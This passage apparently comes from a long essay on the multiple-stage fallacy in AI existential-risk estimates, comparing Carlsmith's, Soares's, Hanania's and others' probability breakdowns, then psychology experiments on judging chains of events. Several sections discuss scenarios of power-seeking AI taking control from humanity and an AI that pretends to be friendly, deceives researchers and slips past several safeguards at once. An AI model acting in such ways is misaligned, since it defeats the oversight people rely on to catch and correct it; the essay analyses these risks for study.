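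The reply is a good one, but it concerns how likely each part is to go well, not whether the parts are related. Suppose there is a 60% chance that training methods carry over well to new situations. If they do, engineers have a 99.9% chance of handling each change well, and if they don't, the chance is 70%. On average, each change has an 88% chance of going well, and multiplying 24 such numbers gives a 5% chance that they all do. The correct figure is 59%, nearly all of it from the case in which the methods carry over. With these invented numbers, the result depends almost entirely on the 60% and hardly at all on the number of changes.

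Another reader pointed out that "success so far" can mean different things. If a team notices and fixes a problem, then does the same with a second, it has shown that it can repair damage but not that it can prevent problems, and its two failures to prevent them count against it. If the team had prevented the earlier problems, that would be some reason to hope it would prevent the next one. Someone who assumes that the earlier conditions held must therefore decide how they held before raising the later probabilities.

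In a further reply, a reader denied that all 24 things have to go right by a fixed date. As people get better at containing AI, they may be able to keep control of systems that would have been lethal a few years earlier, so the second period keeps moving further into the future. Doomimir's list gives this route to survival no probability, though it may be unlikely, since the reader thought such containment as doubtful as the solution Doomimir was looking for.

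Pessimists can also arrive at a high risk estimate by listing many ways for things to go wrong. TFD, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*. With ten routes to an outcome, a moderate-sounding 10% for each makes the outcome certain if the routes exclude one another, and 65% likely if they are independent. If the correct figure for each is 2%, the correct totals are 20% and 18%. TFD notes that people rarely write such sums down. They tend to say that the case for an outcome is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would bring it about, and let the reader imagine the inflated total.

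Jeff Kaufman had this problem with his cryonics estimate, which listed things that could go wrong. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he admitted that his first version included so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a second version, though Yudkowsky still regarded the corrected list as a trick. Kaufman also explained that a forecaster can detect the problem by checking the parts against the whole. For example, someone who gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China is inconsistent, unless they expect to fight both countries or neither. Kaufman had also decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, which made it harder to choose a list that would produce the answer he wanted.

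### Five ways to avoid disaster

A recent dispute about AI tests the charge on a short list whose author knew about the charge. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and thought they were far too sure. He listed five things that might prevent the catastrophe and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had not prevented it.

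| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| More advanced methods make them safe | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

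He did not find 2.6% reassuring, and pointed out that it made AI a more likely cause of death than a car accident. The estimate also covers only AI that acts against its makers' intentions. He gave perhaps another 8% to the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

The blogger answered the charge in advance. He agreed that the error is real but said it doesn't rule out every argument in stages. He added that people also accept long arguments without multiplying the probabilities. He didn't think he was committing the fallacy, because he had explicitly assumed at each point that the other safeguards had failed. He contrasted this with Silver's forecast, in which a candidate who got through the first three stages would very probably have got through the rest.

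### Why saying "conditional" is not enough

Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026), he accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that the blogger had avoided the most obvious mistakes, but argued that someone may tell himself he is conditioning on the earlier stages without doing so.

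His first piece of evidence is a remark in the review that if we take the "outside view" on each step, many steps are uncertain. Taking the outside view means judging a case by what usually happens in similar cases, without relying on its details. Harms replied with an example. To survive a century with superintelligence, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on. Someone estimating these probabilities may feel, when he gets to 2093, that he knows little about that year and that 99% sounds reasonable. If he assigns 99% to each of the hundred years, the chance of surviving the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of disaster.

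The 63% comes largely from the choice of a year as the unit. If he had given 99% to each decade instead, the chance of disaster would have been about 10%, and if he had given 99% to each month, disaster would have been almost certain. Because the same 99% leads to three incompatible estimates depending on the unit of time, "99% sounds reasonable" cannot be a view about the danger of superintelligence.

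It also gives every year the same chance of survival, even though reaching 2093 would be evidence that the world is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world with superintelligence is safe, and otherwise it has a 10% chance of disaster every year. The chance of surviving the first year is then 95%. After 67 years without a disaster, the world is almost certainly safe, and the chance of surviving the next year is about 99.99%.

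A five-item list can't go wrong as badly as a hundred-item one, and the example doesn't show that any of the blogger's five numbers is mistaken. Harms's more damaging objection is to the third number, which applies only if ordinary training has failed. The blogger's reasons for optimism here include directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding the behaviour developers want) and training it in many different environments. But under the previous condition, those methods have already failed, so he has counted the same evidence twice. Some of his other reasons still apply, such as using later AI systems to help with alignment research.

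Harms first thought the condition about ordinary training meant one technique, training an AI on people's ratings of its answers. A reader suggested that the blogger meant current methods in general, and the blogger confirmed it. This makes the overlap worse, because testing an AI in staged situations and reading its written reasoning are also current methods, and the blogger lists both under more advanced methods.

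Harms suggested merging the two conditions. If the first approach has a 70% chance of working, and the second has a 70% chance if the first fails, there is a 91% chance that one or the other works. Merging the conditions doesn't change the arithmetic, but it lets the blogger check whether 91% matches his direct estimate of the chance that alignment methods of any kind will succeed in time. If his direct estimate is 80%, that implies a risk of 5.8%, more than double his published figure.

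The conditions could also share a cause, like failures of the spare pumps in a reactor. An AI that only pretends to be friendly might get through ordinary training, deceive the researchers who try more advanced methods, and avoid giving any warning. Three safeguards that each seem fairly likely to work would then fail together. If there were a 5% chance of such an AI, and the blogger's numbers were otherwise right, the risk would rise to about 6%.

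Harms was less careful with the warning. He wrote that for it to save humanity, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted the blogger's own remark that five conditions at 80% each come to about one in three, and called the blogger's 60% "insanely overconfident". This repeats the third error, because the 80% is a round number borrowed from another list, and people who had noticed the danger and joined forces against it would have a better than usual chance of winning. Five conditions at 90% each would give almost exactly 60%. Harms may still be right that governments would respond to a frightening AI by racing to build their own, but he could have made that claim without the multiplication.

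### Which objections are about AI

The objections would change the blogger's 2.6% by very different amounts. Harms did not propose the 70% and 50% in the last two rows, which are only illustrations.

| Change to the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| A warning leads to a shutdown 33% of the time | 4.4% |
| A 5% chance of an AI that defeats the three middle safeguards together | 6.1% |
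| Alignment methods of all kinds have a 70% chance of success | 8.6% |
| Alignment methods of all kinds have a 50% chance of success | 14.4% |

A reader who knew nothing about AI could see that the blogger had used the same evidence twice, that a common factor might link his safeguards, and that Harms had divided the warning into five parts without conditioning them on one another. These points about method are good reasons to think 2.6% is too low as an estimate built on the blogger's own beliefs, but they don't show how much too low. Whether alignment methods have a 91%, 70% or 10% chance of success depends on how AI systems behave when they become more capable, which is the subject of most of Harms's essay. He thinks existing systems look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do serious harm, whereas the blogger thinks their good behaviour is evidence that training works.

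Harms's objection about omitted routes depends partly on what the estimate is meant to cover. He mentions people misusing AI, which the blogger had estimated separately. He also mentions a single hostile system among many friendly ones and a gradual loss of human influence, neither of which fits easily into the five conditions. The blogger should add some probability for these if he wants a figure for every kind of AI catastrophe.

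The general accusation seems to have achieved little by itself. The host of a debate programme commented under Harms's essay that he had warned the blogger that the multiple-stage fallacy was a huge trap in complex subjects, but could not identify what was wrong with the blogger's stages. Harms made progress because he identified particular numbers and explained what was wrong with the reasons behind them.

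He also proposed a shorter list with two conditions: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do build it, things might still be fine. On the blogger's numbers, there is about an 85% chance that people build it and don't shut it down in time, and a 3% chance of catastrophe if that happens. The product is still 2.6%. The shorter list makes the 3% explicit, which the longer one never does, and this is the number that the book's title contradicts. Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, given that somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed.

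By the same arithmetic, Yudkowsky and Soares can put the chance of catastrophe at 95% once somebody builds superintelligence only if they give the four other conditions on the blogger's list an average probability of nearly 99% each. The blogger finds this implausible because each condition is controversial. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that all four depend on a single claim, that people cannot control something much more intelligent than themselves, and that anyone who is 95% sure of it should expect the four conditions to follow. The blogger would then have to dispute that claim, because counting the conditions again would assume that they are separate.

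## Which side of the question is broken into conditions

If an outcome has several necessary conditions, its opposite usually does too, so an analyst can list conditions for either one. For a village on a low coast to flood in the next fifty years, a severe storm has to arrive at high tide, the barrier has to fail, and the pumps have to fall behind. For the village to stay dry over the same period, the council has to keep paying for repairs, the sea has to rise no faster than the engineers assumed, and developers have to leave alone the marsh that soaks up the overflow. Someone who knows little about these conditions might give each one a 50% chance. Multiplying the chances in each list would then give a 12.5% chance of a flood and a 12.5% chance of no flood.

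The village either floods or it doesn't, so these chances should add up to 100%, not 25%. The sum is a useful check. If both lists contain only necessary conditions, each product is an upper bound, and the two must add up to at least 100%. If both lists are sufficient, each product is a lower bound, and the two add up to at most 100%. With a total of 25%, either some of the 50% figures are too low or some of the conditions are not necessary. Some are unnecessary here, because a village with a neglected barrier stays dry if no severe storm comes. But someone who had written and trusted only the list for staying dry would have concluded that a flood was 87.5% likely.

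### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The same choice arises with AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity permanently by 2070, and listed what such a catastrophe would require. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over humans.

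| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
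| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the reduction comes from the two premises at 40%. Carlsmith found it hard to judge how difficult safe systems would be to build. Ordinary testing should reveal many dangerous tendencies before release, but a system might hide them, and companies under competitive pressure might release it anyway. He also argued that people might recover control after a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, rather than lose power altogether. He asked readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending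 on his mood.

He knew of Yudkowsky's charge and conceded that he might be making all three errors. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, since people might, for example, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity or deploy them by accident. He therefore called his estimates lower bounds, and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. But he thought the premises captured his main uncertainties, and he said he would feel much less worried if one of them turned out to be false.

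Carlsmith also had two doubts about the story as a whole. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with already shared his concern. He tried to allow for both doubts in the probabilities, which risks counting them several times. A doubt about the whole story should lower the total only once. Taking a tenth off the total would have lowered it from 5.1% to 4.6%, but taking a tenth off each of the six probabilities would have lowered it by almost half. He did not say how he applied the discount.

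### The shorter version and the positive version

Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises to see whether the number of premises mattered. He gave 65% to such systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the dangerous ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The result was again about 5%. If his estimate had been low because he was cautious about each premise, the shorter list should have produced a higher number.

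The match is weaker evidence than it looks. He was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make his numbers agree, so it mainly shows that he was consistent, though not perfectly. Any future that meets all six premises also meets the three, so the shorter list must be at least as probable as the longer one, yet its product is 4.6% and the longer list's is 5.1%. The gap is too small to matter, but his critics would expect the longer list to give the lower number.

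He also turned every premise into a reassuring claim, so that "there will be strong incentives" at 80% became "there won't be strong incentives" at 20%. Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of the six reassuring claims is true, so the chance of avoiding it is about 95%. He did this to catch readers who think it virtuous to be sceptical of any claim put to them. If such a reader gives 30% to each of the six alarming premises, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3⁶, or 0.07%. If the same reader gives 30% to each of the six reassuring claims, each has a 70% chance of being false, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.7⁶, or 12%, which is more than 160 times as high.

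So the positive version can detect a habit of doubting whatever claims are presented, but not the effect of a long list. Catastrophe still requires all six positive claims to be false, while survival requires only one to be true. Nate Soares made this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, pointing out that giving 50% to each of six such claims makes survival 63/64 likely, or over 98%. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the positive version only as a test of framing.

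### Soares's two estimates

Soares answered the three-premise version with numbers of his own.

| Condition | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

He suspected that he had not escaped the fallacy himself, and guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower answer. Choosing numbers quickly, to the nearest five, he wrote 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. A longer list may be less probable because it requires more, but in his view this one required almost nothing new, since he had given 100% to strong incentives and an AI can hardly disempower humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage. His answer fell by eight points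 because both of his earlier 95% figures had become 90%.

Rounding probably explains part of this. In the shorter list, Soares gave 95% to dangerous systems causing a catastrophe. The longer list splits that into three conditions: the systems do great damage, people permanently lose power, and that loss is a catastrophe. With the last at 100%, the other two would have to be about 97.5% each to multiply to 95%. Someone rounding to the nearest five has to write 95% or 100%. Soares wrote 95% for both, which lowers the product to about 90%.

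But his experiment also counts against the charge. On the same six premises, Carlsmith got 5% and Soares got 69%. That 64-point gap is much larger than the eight points by which Soares's own answer moved when the length of the list changed. The format did not stop Soares, who is pessimistic about AI, from reaching a pessimistic answer, and he said himself that the gap implied a serious disagreement about the subject.

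Soares and Carlsmith disagreed most about what happens once people are using dangerous systems. Soares thought that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world would rarely get a warning on that scale. If it did, he expected people to ignore it. He argued that the coronavirus had cost perhaps ten trillion dollars, and governments had still not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thought that an AI which killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would provoke bans and an extreme international reaction. He was sympathetic to the claim that few systems could do great damage without also being able to defeat humanity, and had been thinking about raising his 40% for humanity losing power. Raising that number to 80% would double his overall estimate to 10%.

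In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate was now above 10%. He gave no new probabilities for the premises, but modest changes would have been enough, such as to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95%. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, to help design the character of its model Claude. In his explanation of the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that technology of this kind destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. That estimate has no deadline and does not depend on the six premises, so it doesn't show whether he had changed his mind since 2022.

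His 80% for incentives left 20% mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised tools would do most of the work, with little need for systems that combine planning with an understanding of power. Some readers have misread the 80% as the chance that anybody would try to build AI agents, which looks absurd now that companies compete to sell them. A reader who now treats it as certain that such planning systems are possible and that the incentives to build them exist, and keeps his other four numbers, gets an overall risk of 9.9%.

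### A list of requirements for survival

Soares wanted Carlsmith to list the requirements for survival as well and reconcile them with the requirements for catastrophe, rather than only shorten the catastrophe list. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community that takes the danger seriously. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse these numbers. He used them to show what it feels like when survival is the outcome that depends on several conditions.

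Adding Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe brings the total to 27.5%. As with the village, if both lists consist of necessary conditions, some of the probabilities must be too low. If the conditions on each list are together sufficient, the products are lower bounds. The remaining 72.5% then covers futures that neither list describes, so the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 77.5%.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. There is some chance of getting through with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He was right, and the important question is how much chance. Suppose humanity is certain to survive if all three conditions hold and has a 40% chance if any of them fails:

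0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4 = 0.535

The probability of catastrophe is then 46.5%. To get back to a 95% chance of survival without changing the three probabilities, humanity would need about a 94% chance of surviving even when it lacks at least one of time, an easy problem and competent researchers. Some people believe this, for instance because they expect governments to react strongly to early accidents. But it is a substantial claim, and anyone who reads only the list of requirements for catastrophe would make it without noticing.

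### How many hurdles an outcome really has

Carlsmith found the example helpful but did not accept that every question needs the same treatment. Some claims do require many things to be true. He imagined a prediction that on New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Anyone judging that prediction should estimate the probabilities of its parts more or less separately and multiply them. In his view, the skill lies in finding how much a claim requires and listing only that. He would also turn any common factor, such as whether Trump is an effective campaigner, into a premise.

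Logic alone does not determine which side to break into conditions, since "the village floods" and "the village does not stay dry" are the same claim. It is more helpful to check whether each condition is necessary. A person can avoid Carlsmith's New Year's Day just by missing the shark, so there is no plausible list of things that must all go right to avoid it. By this standard, his list for catastrophe is better than Soares's example of a list for survival. Almost any story in which AI permanently takes power from humanity includes capable AI and enormous damage, whereas people could survive even if one of Soares's three conditions failed, whichever one it was.

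But some of Carlsmith's premises are parts of a single process. An AI that takes power from everyone will have done a trillion dollars of damage along the way, so listing both premises splits one obstacle in two. Their probabilities, 65% and 40%, multiply to 26%. Carlsmith can check that figure by asking directly how likely humanity is to lose power once dangerous systems are tempting to deploy. He thought the argument needed at least about three premises: AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He saw these as separate claims that people can reasonably doubt for unrelated reasons.

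Survival also depends on several conditions. Carlsmith expected many organisations to be able to deploy such systems, with widely varying degrees of caution. If there are ten, and each independently has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it is only about 60%. His breakdown includes all of these conditions in a single premise, the 65% chance that systems in use do great damage, so a reader who looks only at the table sees six conditions for catastrophe and none for survival.

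Soares agreed that some claims require more than others. He thought survival requires several things to go right, and that Carlsmith had made it look far too likely by treating the failure of any one condition for catastrophe as enough for survival. Raising the probabilities of the later conditions sufficiently would avoid this, but Soares saw no sign that Carlsmith had done so.

They also discussed what could link the premises. Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of making AI safe had much to do with when it arrives or how well governments respond. The best general link he could suggest was that "Eliezer is right about stuff". If Yudkowsky's whole outlook were correct, all the pessimistic answers would be more likely together. He sketched an alternative argument with only two steps, that AI arrives by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about how dangerous it is.

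Some invented numbers show how different the result can be. If there is a 65% chance that AI arrives, a 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if he is, the product is 11.7%, before adding any risk from the cases where he is wrong. Keeping the total at 5% would require a less than 9% chance that he is right. That may be reasonable, but estimating the six premises does not involve making that judgement.

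### What the reviewers' answers show

A dozen reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates of the overall risk ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, compared their answers premise by premise. In thirteen of the fifteen possible pairs of the six premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher one too. The post suggests that reviewers' general beliefs explain this pattern. For example, someone who thinks that technologies tend to change suddenly will expect AI to be hard to make safe and to take over quickly.

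If the pairs were unrelated and each was equally likely to lean either way, a result this lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time. The post's author told readers to put almost no trust in this figure. The pairs are related, because each premise belongs to five of them. The author also dropped one reviewer and filled in Soares's missing answers by dividing his 95% figures evenly among several premises, which makes him look pessimistic about each of them. The author admitted that they might have left the calculation out of the post if it had come out the other way.

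Even a perfect correlation would not show that anybody had made an error. A reviewer can make every probability properly conditional on the earlier ones and still be optimistic throughout, because optimism about AI may be correct. The correlation matters more to a reader who does not know which reviewer to believe. Ten reviewers, including Soares, gave a number for all six premises. There are two obvious ways to combine them:

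| Method | All ten reviewers | Without Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each premise, then multiply the averages | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Multiply each reviewer's own answers, then average the products | 17.0% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the averages treats the premises as unrelated, while averaging the products keeps each reviewer's probabilities together, as the election model did for strong and weak candidates. If we trust each reviewer equally, the second row is correct, and it is about twice as high as the first whether or not Soares is included. The reviewers were not a random sample, and a few pessimists account for most of the 17%, so 17% is not a good estimate of the risk. But a reader who picks a middling probability for each premise because informed people disagree will underestimate the product in the same way.

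One reviewer, who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% and then put the overall risk at 65%.

### Eight ways for the pessimists to be wrong

Optimists can also frame the question in terms of how many arguments they have. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, argues that sceptics need only one correct argument against people who expect AI to kill everyone. If there are ten such arguments, each with a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. He then lists eight claims that seem reasonable to him, with probabilities he says he made up.

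| Way for the pessimists to be wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% |
| Making AI safe turns out to be fairly trivial | 30% |
| AI seeks power only if people program it to | 25% |
| AI is simply benevolent | 10% |
| AI finds it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% |
| AI systems keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
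| People are fundamentally mistaken about what intelligence is | 35% |

The chance that all eight reassuring claims are false is 12%, so Hanania concludes that the pessimists are 88% likely to be wrong. The arithmetic is the same as when a catastrophe is broken into necessary conditions. He multiplies the probabilities of eight conditions, each of which is that one of the reassuring claims is false. He is right that several weak arguments can add up to a strong case, provided that they are separate and that any one of them, if correct, would prevent the catastrophe.

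Hanania admits that his arguments are not entirely separate. If AI seeks power only when people program it to, that is one reason why making it safe might be trivial, and the claims about diminishing returns and the nature of intelligence are similar. Removing one claim from each pair, the one given a 25% chance, raises the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 22%. Hanania expects most changes to lower the estimate, because there are more ways to divide the arguments than to combine them. He writes that if he spelled out every way of making AI safe, the pessimists' case would look worse. But spelling out the ways should not change the total. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that safety is trivial, the different ways of achieving it must share that 30%. Five independent ways at 10% each would bring the total to 41% instead.

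The claims may also share a cause. Return to his simpler example of ten arguments at 20% each, and suppose there is a 50% chance that the pessimists understand AI well, in which case each argument against them has only a 2% chance of being correct. Otherwise each has a 38% chance. The average is still 20%, but the chance that all ten fail is now

0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.62¹⁰ = 0.41

The pessimists would be wrong 59% of the time, not 89%.

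A reader of the essay pointed out that one could equally list ways AI might kill everyone, any one of which would be enough. Eight are easy to think of, such as a rogue system seizing power, a terrorist using AI to design a virus, or automated armies starting a war. With Hanania's eight percentages, they give an 88% chance of doom. Someone who accepted both lists would think humanity had an 88% chance of dying and an 88% chance of not dying. If each item were sufficient, the two totals could not add up to more than 100%, so this person would have to lower some of the numbers or admit that some items do not guarantee the result. TFD's warning about disjunctive arguments for catastrophe applies equally to disjunctive arguments for safety.

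Hanania then multiplies his 12% by a 60% chance that people could in theory do something about the danger and a 60% chance that politics would allow it, and gets 4%. He thinks this is high enough for some people to work on the problem. The 4% is probably too high because the conditions are related. The 12% covers futures in which safety is not trivial, AI is not benevolent and systems don't restrain one another, and a solution is less likely to exist in those futures.

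Others have used longer lists of the same kind and reached less reassuring results. Liam Robins assessed eleven claims that would each defeat the case for doom. As he recalls in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he gave the claims the equivalent of about an 8.5% chance each of being true, which left a 37.5% chance of catastrophe, three times Hanania's figure. He thought that was far too high, so he adjusted for various biases and for factors outside the model. This reduced the estimate to about 3%, and he titled his original post *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. A year later he raised it to 17.42%, partly because he had changed some of his eleven answers. His original discount divided the odds of catastrophe by about seventeen, so it affected the conclusion more than most changes to the list could have.

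### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from survival for a different reason. They observe that when people hear a story about how AI destroys humanity, they naturally reply that it is speculative. Asking how humanity survives makes optimists tell a story too, and that story may be just as speculative. The paper describes four such stories. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"), or humanity might ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). Powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable any system whose goal is to destroy humanity.

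Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of each story assuming the earlier ones have failed. Hanania did not do this with his eight claims, so the overlaps between them inflated his total.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
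| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Has most faith in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Has most faith in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist, a difference of only about three times. The same disagreement can therefore look enormous or modest depending on whether people report the chance of destruction or the chance of survival.

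Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable because each story faces difficulties, and they conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%. Their simplest argument considers someone who gives the two kinds of plateau a combined chance of 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, that person must be at least 75% sure that safe goals or oversight will then save humanity.

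This is persuasive as a challenge to anyone who has never considered the question, but less persuasive as a minimum estimate of the risk. Optimists have to supply the survival stories, but catastrophe requires every story to fail, so each added story lowers the estimate. The moderate optimist's 6.25% comes from four stories at 50% each, and the philosophers allow that there may be other ways to survive. A fifth story at 50% would reduce the risk to 3.1%, and a sixth to 1.6%.

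One difficulty they raise also affects Hanania's list. If extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, AI might never become much cleverer than people, but millions of human-level systems could still run the economy and the weapons, and a conflict with them could be disastrous. Diminishing returns are therefore not sufficient for safety, although Hanania counts them as one way the pessimists would be wrong.

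Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity survives for a few thousand years, while Carlsmith stopped at 2070, so the similarity between their 5% and his is a coincidence. A ban with a 90% chance of lasting through each century, given that it has lasted so far, has only a 35% chance of lasting through all ten centuries of a thousand years. Survival can happen in any of four ways, but each needs something to keep going right. Listing only the four ways therefore makes survival look more likely than listing only the ten centuries does.

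Another approach is to estimate the probabilities of different scenarios instead of breaking either side into necessary conditions. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in the same contest as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper, used scenarios meant to cover every catastrophe that AGI could drive. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, it put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 6% through loss of control and about 12% from all AGI-related causes. When scenarios cover every possible future, including the good ones, without overlapping, their probabilities must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another. This treats catastrophe and survival the same way. But an analyst who is unsure how to divide the 100% may split it evenly, which makes the estimated risk 30% if three of ten scenarios end badly and 60% if six do.

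## What experiments show about judging chains of events

Critics of breakdowns trust a direct estimate of a risk more than a product of estimates for each condition, and defenders trust the product more. Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared people's direct estimates with the correct products, mostly using spinners and marbles so that the experimenter knows the right answer.

### Direct estimates of a chain run too high

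Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed about 200 people in Oregon sets of three spinners, each a disc partly coloured black, and asked how likely all three arrows were to stop in the black. The correct answer is the product of the three black shares. Each person judged twelve sets, and 78% of them rated at least one set as more likely than its least likely spinner alone.

*Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice* (Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, 1971) and *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) reported errors of similar size in earlier experiments. The table gives the average estimates.

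| Three events, each with a probability of | Correct answer | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel | Fischhoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 30% | – | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | – | – | 8% |

Fischhoff's participants overestimated the less likely chains by a larger factor. Their estimates were almost three times too high in the first row and about forty times too high in the last.

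Changing the presentation made little difference. Fischhoff told some people that the arrows would spin one after another, and others that they would win $100 if all three landed in the black. Another group read that the spinners stood for a landfill leaking, the chemicals reaching someone, and that person falling ill. He also gave people blank spinners and asked them to colour in enough of each to make the overall chance of success 25%. They coloured about 40% of each disc, which gives an overall chance of 6%.

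The same people judged single spinners quite accurately, apart from overestimating the smallest black areas. If they had multiplied their own estimates on paper, they would have come much closer to the truth. This is good evidence for doing the arithmetic explicitly, but the conditions were ideal for multiplication because the spinners were independent, everyone could see them, and there was no other way to win.

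Fischhoff concluded that it is a bad idea to communicate a small probability by giving people only the larger probabilities that are multiplied to produce it. A list of conditions makes an outcome look improbable only if someone multiplies their probabilities. A reader who saw the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises, which range from 40% to 95%, but not their product of about 5%, would probably guess a much higher risk.

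### Averaging instead of multiplying

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, studied why people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. They had 41 students in Basel watch draws from four boxes of marbles, then estimate the share of coloured marbles in each box and the chance of drawing particular pairs. Students who had to remember their estimates for the single boxes overestimated the chance of the pairs by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for students who could see those estimates on the screen.

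Most of the students working from memory seemed to take an average that leaned towards the less likely event. Suppose one box has 50% coloured marbles and another has 80%. With a weight of 0.8 on the less likely draw, the estimate for drawing two coloured marbles is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56

while the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so people who estimate this way will always put a chain above its weakest link. Even among the twenty students who could see their numbers, averaging described ten better than multiplication did.

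In a separate experiment with 29 students, more practice with the boxes made them better at ranking the pairs. The correlation between their estimates and the true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62. But their estimates were still 17 points too high, compared with 18 before. Direct estimates can therefore rank several chains in roughly the right order even when every estimate is too high.

### Stories about real events

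Tversky and Kahneman found related errors among people working in their own fields. They asked 103 physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of a common symptom and a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone.

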